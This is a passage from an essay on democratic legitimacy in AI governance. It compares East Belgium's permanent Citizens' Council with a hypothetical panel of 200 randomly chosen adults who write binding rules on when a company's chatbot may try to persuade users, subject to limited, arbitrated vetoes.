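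Abiri also measures legitimacy by whether people believe that power is rightful, and that belief can be misplaced. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that people in China saw controversial policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they had a legal form, even without guarantees of rights or independent courts. Abiri concludes that legal form is fragile without public authorship, and he warns that consultation can become merely ceremonial. The Chinese finding is a good reason to check who granted a body its authority, as well as whether people accept that authority.

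East Belgium's parliament must answer its citizens' assemblies, and it also shares power over their agenda. A permanent Citizens' Council chooses the assemblies' topics from suggestions by the parliament, the government or groups of 100 residents, and monitors the politicians' progress. Council members serve for 18 months, and some leave every six months, so there are always experienced members who remember what the politicians promised.

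The council's authority comes from a decree that an elected parliament passed unanimously. Lafont's objection still applies, since residents who dislike the council's choice of topics cannot vote its members out. But choosing housing as a topic does not impose a housing policy, because elected politicians still decide whether to adopt the recommendations. The parliament could also amend or abolish the system.

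An AI company could set up a council like East Belgium's, letting 24 former participants choose the question for the next forum and check what happened to the last set of recommendations. They might ask whether the company should release a product at all. Participants would gain control over the parts of the process where they now have the least, without writing rules for strangers. But the company would still appoint itself to receive the advice, and unlike East Belgium's politicians, it would not face voters.

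### A panel that writes rules on persuasion

Suppose a company wants to give a panel more than control of the agenda. It invites 200 adults, chosen by lot in one country, to write rules on when its chatbot may try to persuade people. The rules apply in that country for two years, and after that until a new panel meets. Each rule takes effect after 60 days unless the company vetoes it. The company may veto a rule only if it is unlawful, impossible for the model to follow reliably, or likely to endanger someone's life. The company publishes these grounds before the panel meets, and an independent arbitrator decides whether a veto fits them.

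The panel decides that the chatbot may not use personal details from earlier conversations to persuade a user of anything, unless the user has asked it to. A smoker could still ask it to remind him of his daughter whenever he wanted a cigarette. But the company notices that the rule would stop the chatbot from mentioning a suicidal man's daughter while urging him to call for help. It vetoes that part of the rule, and the arbitrator agrees that lives could be at risk. The company's sales team would also like an exception for offers of paid subscriptions, but none of the three grounds for a veto covers that, so the rule still applies to those offers.

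The company granted the panel its authority, so it can truthfully say that 200 people wrote the rule under powers it gave them, but not that the public wrote it. To claim that the public did, the company would need a public vote or a decision by the country's parliament, either before the panel met or after it had written the rules.

The scope of the panel's authority is hard to define because persuasion includes both a doctor's chatbot recommending a vaccine and a shopping assistant calling a pair of shoes a bargain. If the company may interpret "persuasion", it can narrow the panel's power without using its veto, so the arbitrator should settle disputes about the word. The remit should also name the products it covers and include their successors. Otherwise, the company could avoid the panel's authority by moving the persuasion to a new app.

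Several people can call the company and the panel to account. The company must publish its reasons for each veto, with test results if it claims that a model cannot follow a rule. An auditor checks whether the chatbot obeys the rules the company does not veto. The panel publishes its own reasons, including the minority's, and users who think a rule has harmed them can appeal to the arbitrator. None of these people can cross-examine all 200 participants, but they can question the reasoning and the evidence.

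A veto fails if it does not fit the published grounds, and a rule takes effect if the company misses the deadline. If the company ignores the arbitrator, a consumer association that signed the contract can take the company to court. The association should not depend on the company for money, and the contract should prevent the company from changing the grounds for a veto once the panel has met.

If the panel's own account is bad, the participants face no consequences. But a petition from users can bring in a new panel to amend or repeal the rule, and the arbitrator can suspend the rule in the meantime if it is causing serious harm. This would give users some control over the rule, though none over the people who wrote it. They have less control over a rule written by the company's own staff. They would need much more control if the company removed the veto, the appeal and the time limit and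 let the same 200 people decide permanently.
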